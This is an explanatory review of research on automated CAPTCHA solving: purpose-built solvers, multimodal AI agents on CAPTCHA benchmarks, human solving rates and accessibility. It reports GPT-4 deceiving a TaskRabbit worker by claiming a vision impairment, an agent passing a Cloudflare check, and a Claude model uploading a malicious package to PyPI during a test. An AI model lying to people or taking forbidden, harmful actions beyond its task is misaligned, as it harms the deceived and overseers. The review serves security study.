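hCaptcha, made by the company Intuition Machines, gained ground in 2020 when Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large number of websites, switched to it from reCAPTCHA over cost and privacy. Intuition Machines designed it largely to get pictures labelled. Companies need labels for training AI, visitors supply them by solving challenges, and the websites that show the challenges earn a small payment. It asked visitors to pick out separate photographs, usually from a set of nine.

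The solver in *A Low-Cost Attack against the hCaptcha System* (Hossen and Hei, 2021) passed 259 of 270 live challenges, or 95.93%, in about 19 seconds each. Hossen and Hei limited it to 2 GB of memory and no graphics card, to see what somebody with very little equipment could do. Only nine kinds of object appeared often in the 5,000 challenges they collected. A public collection contained labelled photographs of all nine, so nobody had to label any hCaptcha pictures. They took a free network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on 45,000 of those photographs, which took under two and a half hours.

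The network correctly classified only about 88% of test photographs from the public collection. If hCaptcha had required all nine photographs to be right, that accuracy would give a pass rate of 32%, far below 96%. In the researchers' trials, hCaptcha often accepted an answer with one wrong choice or one missing. But even if it had always allowed one mistake, the expected pass rate would have been only about 70%. hCaptcha's photographs were probably easier than those in the public collection, which would explain the rest of the gap.

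hCaptcha also seemed to pay little attention to who was answering. The solver did about as well when its browser showed plain signs of automation, and hCaptcha turned requests away mainly when too many arrived at once.

hCaptcha's security team disputed this, saying that its system would have identified the traffic as automated with fairly high confidence and that the researchers would never have seen the additional countermeasures. It said it could not disclose how the system worked, but that websites earn nothing for traffic it flags as automated. This is a fair objection to solver studies in general, because a provider can let a bot pass the puzzle and act against it later. It applies less well to this study, because Hossen and Hei had put hCaptcha on their own website and tried to register 400 fake accounts. hCaptcha's server confirmed the answers as valid, and 369 of the registrations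 succeeded. At a stricter setting, 354 out of 400 did. Their hCaptcha account also showed a small payment for the challenges the program had solved.

### What "100%" meant

In the best-known study, *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) of ETH Zurich reported that they could solve 100% of reCAPTCHA's image challenges. Earlier work had solved 68–71%.

Their network chose the right label from 13 kinds of object 82.4% of the time. It recognised every fire hydrant, 97% of buses, 89% of bicycles and 84% of bridges, but had more trouble with cars. Not every error spoils an answer, since mistaking a taxi for a bus does no harm when the question is about bridges. For the photograph in 16 squares, the researchers used a free network that could recognise only nine of the 13 kinds of object, and the program skipped any challenge about the other four.

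The program could skip challenges and still pass, because Plesner and colleagues ran each session on Google's demonstration page until reCAPTCHA showed its tick, however many challenges that took. In one set of 100 sessions, all of which ended in a tick, the average was 19 challenges and the longest session took 91. The 100% success rate excludes an earlier set, in which every session came from the same network address. In that set, reCAPTCHA stopped letting the program through after about 20 sessions, and the researchers gave up after roughly 200 challenges in a row.

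Sivakorn and colleagues' 71%, by contrast, is the share of single challenges their solver passed. Given four independent tries, it would have passed more than 99% of the time. Plesner and colleagues also cite Hossen and colleagues' study but leave its 83.25% out of the comparison. The rise from about 70% to 100% therefore mostly reflects a change in what the researchers counted.

The more informative result was that the program needed fewer challenges when its browser carried a real person's cookies and browsing history. Cookies are small files that let a site, or a company such as Google, recognise a browser it has seen before. With an empty browser, the program needed 8.4 challenges per session on average and 58 in the worst case. With the cookies and history, the average fell to 2.7 and the worst case to 8. The network and the kinds of puzzle were the same in both cases, and the difference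 was far too large to put down to chance. Plesner and colleagues concluded that reCAPTCHA relies heavily on cookies and browsing history to decide whether a visitor is human.

They then compared the program with a person working under the same conditions. The person needed 3.5 challenges on average and the program 2.7, and the median was two for both. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), which the researchers took as a sign that the test no longer separates people from bots. The evidence for that is thin, because they tested only one person and ran only 50 to 100 sessions per setting, so they could easily have missed a modest difference. The two also faced different puzzles, since reCAPTCHA mostly gave the person the slow grids that replace each photograph and the program the static ones. The comparison shows only that reCAPTCHA did not require noticeably more challenges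 of this program than of this person.

### Free models and patience

Ten years after the study of the food pictures, its lead author tested reCAPTCHA again. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) ran two free models on an ordinary laptop, without training either on CAPTCHA pictures. Each model takes a picture and a phrase such as "a fire hydrant". One estimates how well the whole picture fits the phrase, and the other finds the parts that fit.

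A model like this doesn't need a list of objects in advance. Hossen and Hei had advised hCaptcha to use more kinds of object, so that attackers would have to keep collecting examples, although they expected this to help only for a time. Adding more kinds may hardly help against models that accept any phrase.

Sivakorn and Gottlieb first tested the models on 1,000 saved challenges, counting only exact answers as correct. The model that classifies whole pictures solved 58% of the nine-photograph challenges, which works out at about 94% accuracy per photograph. It solved only 12.7% of the challenges that cut a single photograph into squares, because a square showing part of a tyre and some tarmac doesn't look much like a motorcycle. The model that locates objects solved 43.5% of those. It found most buses and traffic lights but failed on all 24 crosswalks, which are flat markings that it couldn't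 confidently draw a box around. Even a general-purpose AI assistant, which solved 95.5% of the nine-photograph challenges, solved only about half of the divided photographs. Its wrong answers were usually off by one to three squares at the edge of the object.

Then they ran the two free models in 500 live sessions on demonstration and real login pages, with a limit of 20 challenges per session. The solver passed 463 sessions, or 92.6%, typically after three challenges and just under a minute. The browsers had no history or Google account that could have led reCAPTCHA to make the test easier.

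A solver that fails about half of its challenges can still pass nine sessions in ten because it gets to try again. The retry formula gives a program that solves 43.5% of challenges a 94% chance of solving at least one of five. Sivakorn and Gottlieb also credit lenient marking, since reCAPTCHA may accept a square that shows only the motorcycle's rider. Their live results suggest that retries mattered more. The 500 sessions took 2,931 challenges and produced 463 ticks, about one for every six challenges. That rate is well below the models' accuracy on the saved challenges, so reCAPTCHA evidently often asked for another challenge even after a correct answer.

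The headline rates of the live studies therefore measure different things:

| Study | Service | Sample | Pass rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sivakorn and colleagues | reCAPTCHA | 2,235 challenges | 70.78% | 19 seconds |
| Hossen and colleagues | reCAPTCHA | 788 challenges, some with several puzzles | 83.25% | 20 seconds |
| Hossen and Hei | hCaptcha | 270 challenges | 95.93% | 19 seconds |
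| Plesner and colleagues | reCAPTCHA | 100 sessions, no fixed limit on challenges | 100% | not reported |
| Sivakorn and Gottlieb | reCAPTCHA | 500 sessions, up to 20 challenges each | 92.6% | 81 seconds if passed |

Google changed reCAPTCHA's pictures, marking and checks on visitors between the studies, so the reCAPTCHA rows don't show steady progress by solvers against a fixed test. The 2016 method would have failed most of the time by 2019. Each study measured one solver against one service in one period. But in every period somebody found a solver that passed far more often than a site could tolerate, and by 2026 free models running on a laptop could do this.

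Nearly all of the 37 sessions that failed in 2026 ran to the limit of 20 challenges. If the solver had an independent 43.5% chance of passing each challenge, 20 failures in a row would happen about once in 90,000 sessions, rather than once in 14. reCAPTCHA had probably already rejected these visitors and would have kept serving puzzles whatever they clicked. Sivakorn and Gottlieb interpret the failures the same way. They found more failures in sessions with many divided photographs, but those puzzles may not have caused the failures, because reCAPTCHA may give harder grids to visitors it has already rated as suspicious.

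Sivakorn and Gottlieb reported their results to Google on 6 September 2026 and did not release the program that ran the live sessions. Google now lets most visitors through on a risk score, an estimate of how likely a visit is to be automated, and shows the picture grids only to those who score badly. Sivakorn and Gottlieb's main criticism is that this gives a bot that fails the behaviour check a second chance, at a puzzle that free software can solve.

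## General-purpose AI models and agents

In early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could carry out plans in the outside world. In one trial, the model had to get past a CAPTCHA that it could not see, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA. OpenAI described the exchange in technical documents published with GPT-4 that March. A researcher operated the browser for the model, so the trial does not show that it could browse the web on its own.

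GPT-4 got a person to solve the CAPTCHA, as customers of the solving services did in 2010. The new part was that a language model handled the hiring, including answering the worker's question about whether it was a robot.

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which operates a browser to carry out tasks for its user. Later that month a user posted screenshots on Reddit in which the agent was converting a video and came to a Cloudflare box labelled "Verify you are human". It ticked the box, noting that "this step is necessary to prove I'm not a bot", and Cloudflare let it through. This was also less of a feat than it looked. Ticking a box takes no skill, and Cloudflare decides mainly from the browser, the network and the visitor's behaviour. The agent was also running an errand for a real person, so it isn't obvious that Cloudflare should have stopped it. (Some agents now identify themselves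 to the sites they visit.)

### One solver for many puzzles

Earlier researchers all built their solvers for puzzles known in advance. Even the free models of 2026, which accept any phrase, needed a surrounding program written for reCAPTCHA's grids. Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* that a provider can easily defeat such a solver by switching to a different visual challenge.

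A multimodal model is a general-purpose AI model that takes both pictures and text as input. It can read a puzzle's picture together with an instruction such as "click the icons in the order shown" and work out from the instruction what would count as an answer, so nobody has to collect examples of that puzzle first. An AI agent connects such a model to a browser. The agent takes a screenshot, the model chooses an action, such as clicking a certain point, and the agent carries it out. This repeats until the site accepts the answer or the agent stops trying.

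This changes what an attacker pays for. The earlier formula for the cost of a pass, c/p (the cost of an attempt divided by the pass rate), leaves out the cost of building the solver. If that cost is F and the attacker needs N passes, the average cost of a pass becomes

F/N + c/p.

A purpose-built solver is expensive to develop but costs almost nothing to run. A general model costs its user almost nothing up front, but the company that runs it charges for every attempt. If writing a solver costs $10,000, as Motoyama and colleagues assumed in 2010, and a pass from a general model costs five cents, the general model is cheaper for anyone who needs fewer than 200,000 passes. Its user also pays nothing to adapt it when the puzzle changes, as long as the model can handle the new one.

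So a lot depends on how many kinds of puzzle general models can handle. (Several groups have also trained models specifically to solve CAPTCHAs, and these do well on the conventional kinds.)

### The first broad tests

*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a real browser on web pages containing 225 puzzles of 20 types. It left out distorted text and plain picture sorting because simple programs could already do those. Solving the puzzles meant dragging pieces into place, clicking icons in order, lining up sliders or counting objects. Human designers or GPT-4o made the pictures, since the commercial providers don't share theirs.

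People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best agent, running OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40.0%. Agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 25%, and those using the other six models solved 20% or less. Each agent tried one puzzle of each type, so 40% presumably means 8 puzzles out of 20. The true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 64%, and even the top of that range is far below the human score. o3 also cost about four times as much to run as GPT-4.1.

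Luo and colleagues also compared how many steps a puzzle takes according to people and models. For a puzzle with icons to click in order, a person counted three: read the order, find the icons, and click them. o3's output listed five, including memorising the order and checking the page after each click. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that models overthink tasks people do almost automatically.

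Teoh and colleagues did better with Halligan, a solver built around a multimodal model. It plans its actions in the browser and can attempt puzzle types it has not seen before. It solved 60.7% of 2,600 challenges across 26 types, according to the South Korean news agency Yonhap (2026). The increase from 40% to 60.7% is weak evidence of progress in the models themselves, because the puzzles were different and Halligan had a lot of extra engineering.

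*CAPTURE* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) is the largest of the three collections, with 61,464 challenges of 25 types from 31 providers. Unlike Luo and colleagues, Zhang and Zhou took the challenges from providers' own pages and live sign-up forms. They report that the models of the time performed poorly. Separating the instruction from the picture and having the model read the question twice improved results by up to 69%, but the models still could not solve every type.

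An average over 20 or 25 CAPTCHA types is of little use to a website, since each site uses only one or two of them. Zhang and Zhou cite figures that put reCAPTCHA on about 90% of the 11.3 million sites that use a CAPTCHA. A model that is very bad at adding up dice may still pass on nearly all of these sites if it can solve reCAPTCHA.

### Which puzzles fell

*COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports results by puzzle type. It tested seven models on 378 puzzles of 18 types, using saved pictures rather than live sites. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 counted as two because it was tested with and without step-by-step reasoning. The puzzles came from a cleaned-up version of Open CaptchaWorld, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

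The models solved 42.3% on average at the first attempt, and GPT-5 solved 59.4%. Clearer instructions hardly helped, raising the average to 43.4%. The differences between puzzle types were much larger. Eleven of the 18 types had average pass rates above 40%, including picking out an animal, matching objects and following a path to its end. Six stayed below 20%. GPT-5's results on those six, using the clearer instructions, were:

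| Puzzle | First attempt | At least one pass in three attempts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the squares that contain an object | 30% | 66% |
| Click inside the largest region | 20% | 49% |
| Put a dot at the end of a car's route | 15% | 39% |
| Click icons in a given order | 10% | 27% |
| Add up the numbers on dice | 0% | 0% |
| Rotate an object to match another | 0% | 0% |

The last column uses the retry formula from the first section. Each type had only about 21 puzzles, so a score of 0% is compatible with a true pass rate of more than 10%.

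Wang and colleagues call a CAPTCHA type broken when the average pass rate exceeds 40%, forty times the threshold that Bursztein and colleagues used in 2011. By the older standard, GPT-5 broke four of the six puzzles in the table. The higher bar makes some sense because calls to these models cost money. Wang and colleagues put the cost of a pass at under ten cents for the types they call broken, and ten to a hundred times more for the six hard ones. They also cite prices of 0.5 to 2 cents for having a person solve a challenge. Hiring people therefore remained cheaper for the hard types, and GPT-5 may not have been cheaper even for some of the easy ones.

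GPT-5's written reasoning shows where it went wrong. In the car puzzle, it described how to trace the green route to its end, then chose a point more than 700 pixels away. When it had to click icons in order, it usually named the right order but missed the icons. On one dice puzzle, it listed a total for each of the six panels and correctly added them to get 92, but the answer was 69, so it must have misread the dice.

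Showing GPT-5 two solved examples helped with rotation and a little with ordering, but made its performance worse on the puzzle with squares. There, the model repeatedly described the picture from the example, a street festival at night, and concluded that it contained no bridge.

Wang and colleagues added 80 puzzles from other sources to check whether these weaknesses were peculiar to one collection. The models failed all 140 attempts at counting holes and succeeded in 8% of attempts at matching objects by their relation to one another. The researchers had chosen these puzzles because they required counting or exact positions, so the result confirms that such tasks were hard but doesn't show how common they are. The researchers also redesigned one of the easy puzzles to exploit the models' weakness in pointing.

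### Seeing the target without locating it

Fehrensen and Hubler, the two Bern researchers who solved a puzzle with circle-detection mathematics, found that newer models are also better at describing a picture than at pointing to something in it. *Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM* (2026) tested ten puzzles of each of three types from sites that avoid running scripts in the visitor's browser. The visitor has to click the only circle with a gap in it, turn the centre of a picture until it fits its surroundings, or find the insects in a grid of nine pictures.

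| Solver | Open circle | Rotation | Insects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 20% | 10% | 80% |
| Grok 4.20 without reasoning (April 2026) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Grok 4.20 with reasoning (April 2026) | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Ordinary image-processing program | 100% | 100% | not tested |

Grok correctly reported that the only open ring was a cyan one in the lower middle of the picture, but the position it gave was too far off to count as correct. On the rotation puzzle, GPT-4o and Grok did no better than chance, which is one in eight. When the researchers showed the models all eight finished pictures and asked which one fitted, the scores rose to between 50% and 80%. This suggests the models could often recognise the right answer even though they could not work out how far to turn the picture.

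The image-processing program solved a rotation puzzle in 0.006 seconds, while Gemini took 67 seconds and was right seven times out of ten. An attacker doesn't need a general-purpose model for a puzzle that comes down to geometry. Fehrensen and Hubler also gave the models access to such programs, which raised GPT-4o and Grok to 100% on both geometric puzzles. Gemini reached only 80% on rotation because it sometimes overrode the program's correct answer. These results undercut the COGNITION study's assumption that tools could not compensate for a model's errors about position, and that its results therefore set an upper limit on how well agents could perform.

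Grok scored 10% on insects, the strangest result in the table. Without reasoning, it found the insects but gave the wrong square numbers. In one case it placed an insect in the middle row on the left, which is square 4, but answered 5. It sometimes answered 10, though the grid has only nine squares.

*Lost in the Grid* (2026) tested models on game-like boards rather than CAPTCHAs, and its results suggest that the models miscount rows and columns. One model located 40.4% of targets on 6-by-6 boards and 8.8% on 12-by-12 boards. Three quarters of another model's wrong answers named a square next to the target. Printing the coordinates along the edge raised accuracy by 12.5 to 71.7 percentage points, while changing how the squares looked made little difference.

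Ten puzzles per type are enough to tell 10% from 100%, but not 70% from 80%. Fehrensen and Hubler also used GPT-4o, a two-year-old model, because in OpenAI's newer models they could not fix the settings that make results repeatable. The table can't show how OpenAI's 2026 models would have done. Pointing may not have been a lasting weakness, since Gemini already had a perfect score on the open circles.

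### The clock

Live sites impose a time limit, which none of the offline tests did. *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, by the bot-detection company Roundtable, tested three models on Google's picture grids in late 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. GPT-5 passed 28% of the time because it reasoned for so long that the challenges kept expiring.

GPT-5 had the best overall result in the COGNITION study. Its long reasoning did not lower its score there, but on a live page it reduced GPT-5's pass rate to less than half that of the other models. A model's accuracy on saved pictures can therefore be a poor guide to its pass rate on a website, even if the site checks only the answer.

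### The models of late 2026

All but one of the models in these tests date from the first months of 2026 or earlier, and their makers have since released stronger ones. *HLL* (2026), which tested agents on ten families of interactive puzzle, reported in June that a leading model already performed well overall. Several models copied distorted text perfectly or almost perfectly. Most models did much worse at clicking icons in order and putting scrambled tiles back in place, though individual models did well on those too.

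By November the older CAPTCHA benchmarks were too easy to be much use for comparing the best models. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes existing benchmarks as "largely solved" and compares its own with two of them, including Open CaptchaWorld. Eighteen months earlier, the best agent tested on Open CaptchaWorld had solved 40% of its puzzles.

Ding and colleagues therefore wrote 125 new puzzles that require understanding three-dimensional space. A player might have to move a sofa round the corner of a corridor, say which objects stand behind a cylinder, or work out where the holes will be when a folded and punched sheet is opened. Agents saw only screenshots and acted only with mouse and keyboard. They had no time limit but only one submission per puzzle. Each model played three versions of every puzzle.

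| Player | Puzzles solved | Solved in all three versions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 57.9% | 32.0% |
| Kimi K3, the best model with freely available weights | 32.0% | 7.2% |

The human solvers were three of the study's authors who had not helped build the puzzles. They may be better at solving them than the average visitor, so the real gap could be smaller than 20 points.

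The models ran at a medium reasoning setting to keep their times near the half minute that people needed. More reasoning helped some models a great deal. At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra solved 83.2% of one version of the puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score rose from 29.6% at its lowest setting to 74.4% at its highest, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's stayed around 30% at every setting. A short time limit on a website would remove part of the gain from more reasoning.

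The failures differ from those of 2025. Ding and colleagues sorted 380 failed attempts by the three strongest models and found none caused by a click in the wrong place. In 57% of them, the model had misread the picture, most often by misjudging depth or distance. In one attempt, a model straightened a crooked photograph, judged the result level and submitted it three degrees off. The comparison with GPT-5's missed icons is not exact, because these agents could see where each click had landed and correct it, whereas GPT-5 had to answer from a single picture. Still, requiring exact pointing had looked like one of the most durable defences a year before, and it no longer stopped the best models.

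Ding and colleagues also examined 293 failures by three models whose full reasoning can be read, to see how extended reasoning goes wrong. In 68% of them, the decisive mistake appeared within the first two steps. The models' reasoning included doubts about the mistake in nearly nine cases out of ten, but they abandoned it in only 7.5% and more often justified it. In 74% of the failures, the model reported a detail that was not in the picture. In one, a model described a clear path through a maze where a wall blocked the way, then described the same path after rechecking the image.

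A model may also refuse to try. Gemini 4 Argon failed five attempts because it repeatedly refused to answer, and Ding and colleagues prepared a standard reply for when a Claude model stopped to ask whether it was allowed to solve the puzzle. Because the test pages protected nothing, the test is weak evidence of how often models would refuse on a real sign-up form.

### Two reports from September 2026

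*Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, presents two seemingly contradictory stories that circulated in September 2026. It quotes an account of a transcript, published by Anthropic, in which one of the company's most powerful Claude models had to pick the shape that didn't match the others. The model repeatedly went over the same pictures and questioned each conclusion until the challenge expired. At one point it did not detect that the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window. It also raised the possibility that the test was "broken by design".

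The other story was that GPT-6 Astra had finished all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game by Neal Agarwal that parodies CAPTCHAs. The levels include distorted text, drawing a circle, keeping to a rhythm and parking a car, and players who finish them all get a certificate of humanity. According to Yonhap, an OpenAI developer announced the result. Schneier, who had seen only unofficial reports of it, wrote that it was hard to know what to believe.

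Both can easily be true, because each is a single case and a model that solves three puzzles in four will have many successes and many failures. The game also lets players retry a level, and some human players say they passed parts of it by trial and error. If GPT-6 Astra had the same 74.1% chance on each level as on the puzzles of Ding and colleagues, it would complete 48 levels without a mistake about once in two million games. With up to five tries at each level, it would finish 95% of the time. The real levels vary in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that a completed game is weak evidence of the pass rate on a single attempt.

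The Claude model faced a deadline and was losing time to a problem with the browser window as well as to the shapes, which resembles GPT-5's trouble with Google's grids. The two models may also differ in how long they deliberate. In tests by Ding and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra wrote only about 319 tokens of reasoning per attempt (a token is a word or part of one), while Kimi K3 wrote 24,015 and solved less than half as many puzzles. Ding and colleagues did not test the Claude model from the transcript, so their results don't show how it would compare.

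The transcript also doesn't show that odd-one-out puzzles are safe. The COGNITION study, which used weaker models, had already classed a puzzle about spotting the unusual animal as broken. Yonhap cautions that the game is not a commercial CAPTCHA, so finishing it isn't the same as defeating the systems that protect real sites.

The transcript appears to come from an incident that *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes in more detail. A setup mistake had left Claude Mythos 5 connected to the real internet during a security test, and the model went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. If this is the same incident, the puzzle only delayed the model, because the upload succeeded.

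## Why the puzzles could not simply be made harder

CAPTCHAs have to let people in, which limited how far designers could answer better solvers with harder puzzles. People were never as good at the puzzles as designers hoped. Microsoft's researchers had wanted people to pass about 90% of the time, but by 2010 many text challenges, including Microsoft's own, already fell short of that.

### How fast and how accurate people are

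Bursztein, Bethard and colleagues (2010), in *How Good are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs*, gathered more than 318,000 answers to challenges from popular websites. Most came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, and the rest from a commercial solving service. Three people tried each challenge. On Mechanical Turk, all three typed the same answer to 71% of the text challenges, and an answer took 9.8 seconds on average. All three workers agreed on 93% of the challenges from the payment company Authorize.net, but on only 35% of those from the Russian email provider Mail.ru.

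Bursztein and colleagues didn't have the correct answers, so they estimated accuracy from agreement between workers. They counted two answers as correct if two of the three workers agreed, and one if all three differed. This method is generous, because the estimate can never fall below a third, but seven of the 13 text schemes still came out below 90%, with Microsoft's at 80%. The estimate may still be a few points too low for some sites. It was 93% for eBay, but eBay's records for a week in November 2009 show that users solved 98.5% of nearly 14 million challenges. The researchers suggest that eBay's users asked for a new challenge when one looked too hard.

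A visitor who fails has to start again, so the average time to get in is the time per try divided by the chance of success. An attacker's average cost per pass is likewise the cost per try divided by the success rate. By this measure, Authorize.net's challenge took visitors about 7 seconds and Mail.ru's about 18. Native English speakers spent 9.4 seconds on reCAPTCHA's English words, while everyone else spent 12.8.

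Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) ran a similar study of early-2020s puzzles in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*. They had 1,400 Mechanical Turk workers solve ten puzzles each and compared the results with those of the fastest published attacks.

| Challenge | People, time | People, accuracy | Solver, time | Solver, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 s | 71–85% | 1.4 s | 100% |
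| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| hCaptcha pictures | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 s | 50–84% | under 1 s | 99.8% |
| Geetest (slide a piece into a gap) | 28–30 s | not available | 5.3 s | 96% |
| Arkose Labs (turn an object upright) | 18–42 s | not available | not available | not available |

The table understates how well people do. The solver figures come from earlier papers, which tested programs on different challenges under different conditions. The 99.8%, for instance, is for Google's own network reading single words in 2013. The 71–85% for the checkbox is the share of people Google let through without a picture puzzle, so it reflects Google's judgement of them rather than any mistakes they made. For distorted text, "accuracy" again means agreement between people, and it rises to 73–93% if capitalisation is ignored. Still, solvers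 had at least caught up with people on most of these puzzles.

In the same study, people answered hCaptcha correctly 81.4% of the time on its easy setting and 70.6% on its difficult one. A stricter setting had lowered the success rate of Hossen and Hei's program at registering fake accounts by only about four percentage points. If these figures are roughly comparable, the harder setting reduced people's accuracy more than the program's success. However, the two studies may have used different settings, and hCaptcha changed its pictures over time.

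The half of the workers who thought they were testing sign-up forms took about 27% longer on average than those who knew the study was about CAPTCHAs, presumably because they were doing more work and paying less attention to the puzzle. Older people were slower, by about 0.09 seconds per year of age. In a follow-up, 174 of 574 people gave up before the end, so the results describe people who are willing to solve CAPTCHAs, not all of a website's visitors.

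University students did much better. For *Dazed & Confused* (2023), Searles, Prapty and Tsudik put reCAPTCHA on the account pages of a computing school at the University of California, Irvine, for about 13 months, and told the 3,625 users about the study only afterwards. Four times in five, Google required only a tick in a box, and this took users 1.85 seconds on average. Users who also got pictures needed 10.3 seconds and answered 93% of the puzzles correctly. (Google doesn't reveal which visits included pictures, so the researchers assumed these were the slowest fifth.) This is probably close to the best that people can do, because most of the users were young, many were on campus, near the server, and the site used reCAPTCHA's easiest setting. The researchers also discarded 28 visits that took more than a minute.

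They went on to estimate that people had spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA, worth $6.1 billion at the US minimum wage. The calculation is simple:

- For the five years of distorted text, 100 million challenges a day at 9.8 seconds each come to 497 million hours.
- For the nine years after that, 100 million a day at 3.53 seconds each, the Irvine average for ticks and pictures together, come to 322 million hours.

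The figure of 100 million comes from reCAPTCHA's website in 2010, and the researchers held it constant for the whole period. They call the total a lower bound, and it may well be one, because use of reCAPTCHA probably grew and most people are slower than Irvine's students. W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021) cites Cloudflare's estimate of 32 seconds per CAPTCHA, nine times the Irvine average. However, Google turned down the researchers' request for its data, so the real number of challenges is unknown and the total is only a rough indication of scale. The paper's introduction also attributes all 819 million hours to the checkbox version, although about 60% of them come from the older distorted-text version.

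### Audio challenges

Many blind people use a screen reader, a program that reads a page's text aloud. It can't help with a CAPTCHA's picture, because any text description that let the visitor solve it would let a bot solve it too. The usual alternative is an audio challenge, where the visitor types the words, letters or digits in a recording. In 2009, eBay's users asked for audio only 0.77% of the time, but that came to more than 100,000 challenges in a week.

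Designers distorted the recordings as they did text, usually by adding background voices or noise. In the 2010 study, all three workers agreed on only 31% of the audio challenges. An answer took 28.4 seconds on average, and about half of the workers gave up on the audio tasks. Google's recordings were among the worst, with 35 seconds per try and an estimated accuracy of 35%, so a user would need about 100 seconds to pass. The true accuracy may have been far lower, because the method of estimation could not give a figure below 33%.

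W3C, which develops technical standards for the web, describes other problems with audio challenges in its draft. A visitor can look at a picture until it makes sense, but few audio challenges let the listener pause or rewind. The screen reader may talk over the recording. Recordings in languages other than English are rare. People who are both deaf and blind can use neither the visual nor the audio version, and people with some learning disabilities struggle with both.

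Then speech recognition improved. According to Searles and colleagues' Irvine paper, a program that Bock and colleagues presented in 2017 solved 85% of reCAPTCHA's audio challenges, taking 5.4 seconds on average. In 2010, people had solved an estimated 47% of reCAPTCHA's audio challenges, taking 30 seconds per try. The recordings may have changed in between, so the figures are not directly comparable, but it would take a very large change for people to outperform the program.

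When a site offers both picture and audio puzzles, a bot needs to solve only one of them, so making the pictures harder achieves nothing if the audio is easy. The site can't simply remove the audio, because W3C's accessibility guidelines allow a CAPTCHA only if the site also offers versions that use a different sense. Google seems to have compromised by refusing audio to visitors it finds suspicious and telling them that their computer or network may be sending automated queries. Blind visitors whom Google wrongly suspects then can't continue.

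### Noise and illusions

If harder puzzles hinder people as much as programs, a designer can look for something that hinders only programs, such as adversarial noise. Training adjusts a neural network's numbers to reduce its error. Anyone with a copy of the network can instead keep those numbers fixed and adjust a picture's pixels to increase the error. The changes are too small for people to notice, but the network may now mistake a bus for something else.

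Noise calculated to mislead an image-recognition network has two weaknesses as a bot defence. The designer calculates it against one network, but a solver may use another, on which the noise may have less or no effect. The site also has to show its pictures to every visitor, including people who build solvers, and they can label a noisy picture of a bus and add it to their training data. Hossen and colleagues trained their solver this way, and it then found many more of the objects in reCAPTCHA's noisy pictures, although that noise was visible.

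People and models tend to interpret optical illusions differently. An illusion might arrange the houses and trees of a landscape so that together they form a large letter. People tend to notice the letter, while a model may describe the houses. IllusionCAPTCHA, which Ziqi Ding and colleagues published in 2025, uses illusions to tell people from bots. Wang and colleagues report in the COGNITION study that leading models performed close to random guessing on it. They also cite a 2025 design that uses Mooney images, photographs reduced to patches of pure black and white.

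Random guessing can still be good enough for an attacker. If a visitor chooses from five options, a blind guess passes 20% of the time, and at least one of three guesses at new puzzles passes 49% of the time. The illusion also has to defeat future models, and the ones that IllusionCAPTCHA defeated are now well over a year old.

### Clicking on an animal's eyes

Wang and colleagues looked for puzzles that target the weaknesses they had measured in pointing and counting. They advised websites to ask for exact positions instead of a choice between squares, add counting or simple arithmetic, combine several of these tasks in one puzzle, and keep changing the pictures and wording.

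They tried this on one of the easiest puzzles in their collection, in which the visitor picks the squares that contain a particular animal. In the new version, the visitor has to click within 15 pixels of every visible eye of that animal. The right number of clicks is one or two, depending on whether the animal stands in profile or faces the camera.

| Model | Original puzzle | Eye puzzle |
|---|---|---|
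| GPT-5 | over 95% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1, with and without reasoning | over 95% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | over 90% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 90% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | over 80% | 20.0% |

Some models failed by clicking on the face but missing the eye. Others treated an animal in profile as having two visible eyes and clicked on its cheek, where the second eye would have been.

The paper's summary reports a fall from over 95% to 0%, which is true of the GPT models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still passed 23.3% of the time. At that rate, it would have a 55% chance of passing at least once in three independent tries. The paper doesn't give the number of eye puzzles, but there may have been 30, since the original puzzle had 30 examples and 7 out of 30 is 23.3%. With 30 puzzles, a score of 0% would be compatible with a true pass rate of up to about 10%.

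Wang and colleagues tested no people on the new puzzle. They argue that pointing to eyes comes naturally and that a clear picture is less tiring than a blurred one. Both points are plausible, but on a phone a target that size may be only a few millimetres wide, narrower than a fingertip. People with a tremor or poor eyesight would find it harder still. The advice to add arithmetic raises a similar problem, since W3C points out that even simple sums can shut out people with dyscalculia, a difficulty with numbers. Wang and colleagues do tell websites to test such a puzzle before using it, by measuring how long people take and how often they fail.

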